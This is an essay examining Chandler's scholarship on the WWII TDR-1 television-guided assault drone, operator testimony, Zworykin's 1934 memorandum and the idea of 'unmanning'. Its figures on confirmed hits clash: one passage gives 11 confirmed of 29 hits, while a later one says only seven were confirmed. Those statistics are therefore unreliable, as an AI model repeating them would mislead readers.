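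The Navy now calls the TDR-1 the first unmanned combat air vehicle, which places it in the history of drones instead. Such histories can be selective. *From World War II to Drone Wars*, a 2025 article on Military.com, describes the small, cheap drones that both sides fly in Ukraine as "modern descendants" of America's early guided weapons, because their pilots also watch live video and correct the course in flight. Its examples of early weapons include a television-guided glide bomb and the explosive-laden bombers used in Europe, which it calls America's first test of drones as weapons. It omits the TDR-1, although that was a cheap, one-way aircraft and an operator steered it by live video, so it resembles many of the drones in Ukraine more closely than a worn-out bomber does.

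A resemblance between two weapons does not show that one descended from the other unless people, designs or equipment connect them. McKinnon (2022), in *Automating Violence*, supports Chandler's doubts about such lineages, describing the history of American drones as one of "fits and starts" in which different people wanted pilotless machines for different purposes. The assault drone has one clear connection to post-war missiles through Fahrney, who became the first commander of the Navy's missile test centre at Point Mugu, California. For the drones in Ukraine, the Military.com article shows only that they are steered in a similar way.

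## What the operator controlled, and what Chandler concludes from it

In the thesis, Chandler discusses three accounts by men who watched an attack on a television screen. Two could see the drone going wrong but could do nothing about it, and the third apparently did not know which island he was looking at.

### Three attacks on a screen

On 15 October 1944, James Hall was operating one of the drones that STAG-1 sent against the Matupi bridge. According to his memoir, "a partial windup" in the controls made it veer at the last minute, and it hit a white roof almost exactly in the middle of a red cross. Hall tells the story through a character called Jim Starr, whom Kamikaze Images identifies as Hall himself. He remembered the cross growing on the screen while the stick and rudder had no effect, until the screen went blank. He wondered whether the building was a hospital, and what any survivors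 would think of the Americans.

The official diary places the crash "at the south end of Hospital Ridge" and gives television failure as the cause. The two versions cannot both be right about the cause, because an operator whose picture had failed would not have watched the cross until impact. Hall was writing some forty years later, so he may have had details wrong. But the name of the ridge makes a hospital plausible, and the story does not flatter him. Both versions attribute the crash to the machine, but the diary does not mention a building or anyone inside it.

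Billy Joe Thomas, another control pilot, recalled decades later that he "got shot down once or twice". He had lost control of the drone but still had the television picture, so he was "looking straight down and couldn't do anything about it". In a piloted plane, he added, "it would have been a funeral". Chandler concludes from his pronouns that Thomas identifies with the drone and then separates himself from it, since he first says that he got shot down and then that gunfire brought "it" down. The first pronoun is weak evidence that he identified with the drone, since drivers also say "he hit me" when they mean the car. "Looking straight down" is better evidence, because Thomas was sitting in an Avenger several miles away.

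The third account comes from the flight to Helgoland on 3 September 1944. A man watching a television screen recalled seeing bursts of anti-aircraft fire, then trees, streetcars, barracks windows, an airfield full of aircraft, and the enemy "running by the hundred to take cover". He said the control pilot guided the bomber straight towards the airfield "as if he were in it". In the Army's summary, however, the target was Helgoland's submarine pens. The operator had a poor picture and mistook a breakwater on nearby Dune Island for Helgoland. He lost the picture eight seconds before impact, apparently because gunfire had hit the transmitter, and the controller dived the bomber into Dune Island.

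Barracks appear in both accounts, so the witness may have described Dune Island fairly well while believing it was Helgoland. Chandler concludes that what an operator saw depended partly on the target he expected to see, and this mission supports her. But she treats the phrase "as if he were in it" as the pilot's own experience, when the witness was describing another man's flying.

Chandler calls the combination of involvement and safety "immersion and distance". The picture drew the operator into the dive, while the same equipment kept him miles from the guns. She supports this with the work of Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian media theorist who called television a "cool" medium because its picture has so little detail that the viewer has to supply much of the meaning. McLuhan's idea describes the mistake at Helgoland well, but it is a weaker explanation of why operators felt involved, since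 an operator with a perfectly sharp picture would still have had to steer.

The Navy's own assessment supports her claim that a live picture was not enough to establish what the target was or what had happened to it. Kamikaze Images summarises a memorandum of 30 October 1944 reporting that 29 drones reached their targets, but that the Navy could confirm the results of only 11 and had to estimate the other 18.

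### A machine in place of a suicide pilot

Hall called his memoir *American Kamikaze* but never explained the title. According to a story on a veterans' website, Tokyo Rose, the Americans' name for women who broadcast Japanese propaganda in English, used the phrase for the drone. Kamikaze Images doubts this because Japanese newspapers did not announce the first successful kamikaze attacks until three days after STAG-1's last mission. A later broadcast could still have used the phrase.

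Chandler uses the title because two early advocates of the weapon, Zworykin and Smith, had compared it with a suicide pilot. Zworykin did so in "Flying Torpedo with an Electric Eye", a memorandum to RCA's president, David Sarnoff, dated 25 April 1934 and later printed in RCA Review (1946). Bomber crews came under fire because they had to fly close to their targets, he wrote, and radio-controlled aircraft were of little use once their operators could no longer see them. The Japanese had "evidently" found a solution, he wrote, because newspapers reported that they had organised a "Suicide Corps" to steer torpedoes. Americans could hardly do the same and would "have to rely on our technical superiority".

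Zworykin proposed a small glider with a television camera and radio controls. A bomber could carry four under its wings. Each would weigh 560 pounds, including 300 pounds of explosives and 140 pounds of control equipment, which he remarked would weigh less than one pilot. The operator would keep the crosshairs on the target, and if the glider seemed about to miss, he could steer it through a loop and try again. Marks along the edges of the picture would show instrument readings for flying through cloud. Zworykin also proposed a larger version, an ordinary powered aeroplane with the same controls, which is close to what the Navy later built.

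He thought a coarse picture of 90 lines would be enough, because the target would grow on the screen and the aim would be most accurate just before impact. This reasoning holds once the operator has found the right target. At Helgoland the crew chose the wrong island, and a picture that improves in the last few seconds would have come too late for them to switch to another.

Smith was blunter in his letter of 15 December 1941, writing that "We need no suicide squad" because radio control would provide "a suicide pilot who will not falter". This pilot would obey every order from the controlling plane and fly within 100 yards of an enemy ship before dropping his torpedo. Chandler sees an American stereotype of the Japanese in this unflinching, obedient figure. Japan had no organised suicide corps at the start of the war, and she suggests that Americans may have formed the idea of Japanese suicide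 squads from the country's policy of no surrender.

Chandler says these associations "are tied to the television camera", but in the passage she quotes, Smith makes the comparison without mentioning television. He wanted a pilot who would not lose his nerve, and radio control could provide that without television.

Chandler also relates the drone to three wartime images of the enemy described by Peter Galison, a historian of science. The first was a barely human creature, which is how Americans often portrayed the Japanese. The second was the anonymous target of an air raid. The third was a cold-blooded opponent who was part machine, an image Galison traced to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's work on predicting the path of enemy aircraft. In Chandler's view, the drone connected all three because it stood in for enemy planes in gunnery practice, attacked targets and imitated a suicide pilot.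 Hall's memory fits none of these images neatly, because the picture made him think about the people in the building.

### Was the suicide passage written in 1934?

Chandler read Zworykin's memorandum in the 1946 reprint, published after Americans had learned about kamikaze attacks. RCA had an interest in presenting its engineer as having predicted them, and Sarnoff's introduction credits Zworykin with foreseeing "the threat of Japan's 'Kamikaze'". Chandler writes in the thesis that Zworykin "may have drawn on Smith's ideas", which is possible only if Zworykin wrote the passage after December 1941.

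The passage is more likely to be original. Sarnoff states that RCA Review was printing the full text of the 1934 memorandum, and the wording suits that date. Zworykin never uses the word "kamikaze", and he says the efficiency of suicide pilots "is yet to be proven", which would have been strange to add after kamikaze attacks had inflicted heavy losses on the US Navy. He also says RCA's present television system has 340 lines, when the commercial standard in 1946 was 525, so nobody seems to have updated the text.

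The newspaper reports Zworykin had in mind are harder to identify. In *Theory of the drone 6*, a post on Geographical Imaginations, the geographer Derek Gregory raises the problem that Japan formed its first kamikaze units only in 1944. But Zworykin was writing about men steering torpedoes, and stories of that kind did circulate. An undated item in Time reports that the Japanese navy had asked for volunteers to man a "human torpedo", because it was tired of wasting torpedoes that cost more than $5,000 each. The item may have appeared after April 1934, but Japan had already publicised the deaths of three soldiers who blew themselves up on barbed wire at Chapei in 1932. A surviving copy of the memorandum from 1934 would settle the question.

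The summary printed above the memorandum was certainly written later, since it refers to systems in use "12 years later". The phrase "an actual view of the target" appears in this summary but not in the memorandum. Chandler attributes the phrase to Zworykin and repeatedly uses it as evidence of how he understood television.

### Where the operator goes missing

Chandler also examines Zworykin's grammar. He writes that "the carrier airplane receives the picture viewed by the torpedo", as though the machines were doing the looking. In Hall's memoir, an officer similarly explains that the camera sits in the drone's nose so that "it can look dead ahead at the target". In practice, a human operator looked at the picture and had to interpret it.

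Chandler notes, correctly, that Zworykin mentions an operator only at the end of the paragraph she discusses. But the sentence just before that paragraph describes "the operator being able to see the target". He later describes the operator resetting the torpedo's instruments, and he distinguishes manual control from the automatic pilot. Engineers often describe equipment without mentioning who operates it, so Zworykin's phrasing is weak evidence that he overlooked the person at the controls.

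The Navy's silent film of the July 1944 test is better evidence. A title card labels the drone's condition "NOLO", and the next shot shows it alone on the runway with palm trees behind it. The men who prepared it are out of the frame, so it seems to take off by itself. When drone number 880 tips onto its nose, the crew come into the frame to deal with it, and the film cuts to the next take-off. Chandler reads the accident as exposing people who had been just outside the frame.

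The film then shows the Avenger from outside, with no sign of the operator, and cuts to his television screen. The freighter grows in the crosshairs until the screen turns black, and another camera shows the explosion from a safe distance. Chandler's idea of immersion and distance fits this sequence well, since the audience first shares the operator's view and then watches as a bystander.

Some of these shots have ordinary explanations. Ground crews keep clear of an aircraft taking off with a 2,000-pound bomb, and a camera outside the Avenger could hardly film a man bent over a small screen. The title cards also describe some of what the pictures omit. One reads "At 13:58 control pilot sights target on television screen", so the officers watching the film could not have thought the drone found the ship by itself.

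### From the assault drone to "unmanning"

Chandler's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People, an aircraft, a radio link and a television picture carried out each attack together.
2. The picture involved the operator in the strike while he stayed out of danger, and he had to judge what it showed.
3. The weapon's promoters nevertheless described a machine that saw, obeyed and attacked by itself, like a suicide pilot.
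4. Crashes and lost signals exposed the people whom that description left out.
5. "Unmanned" is therefore a description that people maintain by leaving out their own actions. It is not a plain fact about the aircraft.

In her thesis, Chandler dates the concept of unmanning to the 1950s and the Firebee, a jet-powered target drone built by Ryan Aeronautical. In 1953 the company's magazine described the Firebee as responding to "ghost like controls". In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and imprisoned its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. Ryan's engineers and their Air Force supporters then promoted pilotless aircraft as a way to gather intelligence without the political risk of a captured pilot.

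In her 2020 book, Chandler applies the term "unmanning" to the wartime drone too. She describes unmanning as "a contingent set of situated practices imperfectly made by human, media, and machine", in a passage that Beryl Pong quotes in Society and Space. She also calls the drone "a disavowal of politics by technology". To disavow something here means to know it but act as if it were not so. If a weapon seems to act alone, the people who chose its target are easier to overlook. Chandler also claims, in a passage quoted by Katharine Hall (2021) in *Book review*, that this disavowal helped to "establish conditions for contemporary targeted killing".

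Pong also reports Chandler's view that Americans took the wartime drone as a sign of their moral superiority because it removed the risk to their own side. The 1934 memorandum gives only limited support to this view and to the charge that Zworykin relied on racial stereotypes. Zworykin contrasts Japan with "this country", but he attributes the suicide corps to "psychological training" and claims only technical superiority. Smith's letter is a better example. However, Pong refers to "memoranda", so Chandler may have had other documents in mind.

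### How well the argument holds

In a review of Hall's memoir, the website Kamikaze Images rejects the word "kamikaze" for the TDR-1 because no pilot died in the attack. The objection applies equally to Chandler's title. Chamayou read Zworykin's memorandum and reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Chandler's. According to Geographical Imaginations, he calls the drone's forerunner an "anti-kamikaze" because, unlike the Japanese weapon, it kept its pilot alive. Thomas's remark about the funeral supports Chamayou's view.

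Chandler could answer that Zworykin and Smith made the comparison themselves and she is examining its effects. She also recognises the difference, since she writes that operators could "watch" their deaths on the screen and live. Although neither advocate used the word, "American kamikaze" is a fair label for how they imagined the drone, but it is misleading as a description of the weapon.

Chandler is wrong to say that official discussions left out the argument that drones would save pilots' lives. A few lines later she quotes the final report by STAG-1's commander, Jones, who wrote that drones could "attack with minimal risk to the pilot and crew". Zworykin had also wanted the carrier plane to stay out of range of the guns.

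A more serious difficulty is that the designers' wording does not show what commanders believed. Towers had objected to the programme partly because it would tie up people. In its report on Helgoland, the Army said the operator had mistaken one island for another, and it blamed some other failures in Europe on its personnel. These officers were therefore aware that the drones relied on human crews.

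Chandler's best reply is that disavowal does not require forgetting. A navy can keep careful records of its operators and still leave people out where their presence is awkward. Her strongest examples are the hospital roof missing from STAG-1's diary and the Army's summary of Helgoland, which mentions wrecked barracks but no deaths. But those records leave out the people underneath the drone, which is a separate matter from the operator's absence. A report on a raid by piloted bombers could omit the dead in the same way. To show that remote control made the difference, she would need to compare the drone reports with those of ordinary bomber crews, which she does not do in the thesis chapter.

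Chandler's argument is better supported for the Cold War. After 1960, Ryan and its supporters used the absence of a pilot to win approval for spy flights, so the word "unmanned" had a clear political use. Her wartime chapter contains no document in which an officer approves an attack because the drone seemed to act by itself.

Reviewers have responded favourably to *Unmanning* but concentrate on its general argument. Pong is persuaded that drones express long-standing concerns about military and colonial power and are less new than they seem. Hall values how Chandler uses failures to reveal the politics involved, and singles out the chapter on Israeli surveillance drones in the 1980s. She suggests extending the idea of unmanning to police body cameras. Neither reviewer compares the wartime chapter with other records of the assault drone.

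Shiloh Krupar, Chandler's colleague at Georgetown, writes in her introduction to Antipode's *Book Review Symposium* (2022) that the book "shatters assumptions" that drones were the inevitable result of technical development. She also says that drone aircraft "constantly fail and crash". That is too strong for STAG-1 if the Navy's estimate of 18 hits from 46 launches is right, though the Navy could confirm only seven hits. To promote the book, its publisher, Rutgers University Press, quotes a reviewer in the journal Cultural Studies who praises its "accuracy and efficacy".

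### Chandler's work on military AI

Chandler has since worked on military uses of artificial intelligence. In 2021 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research published *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, her report on gender norms and bias in such systems. She has also taken part in a Danish-funded project on how agency is distributed between humans and machines. In the thesis chapter, she relates the television drone to present-day remotely controlled armed drones, not to AI.
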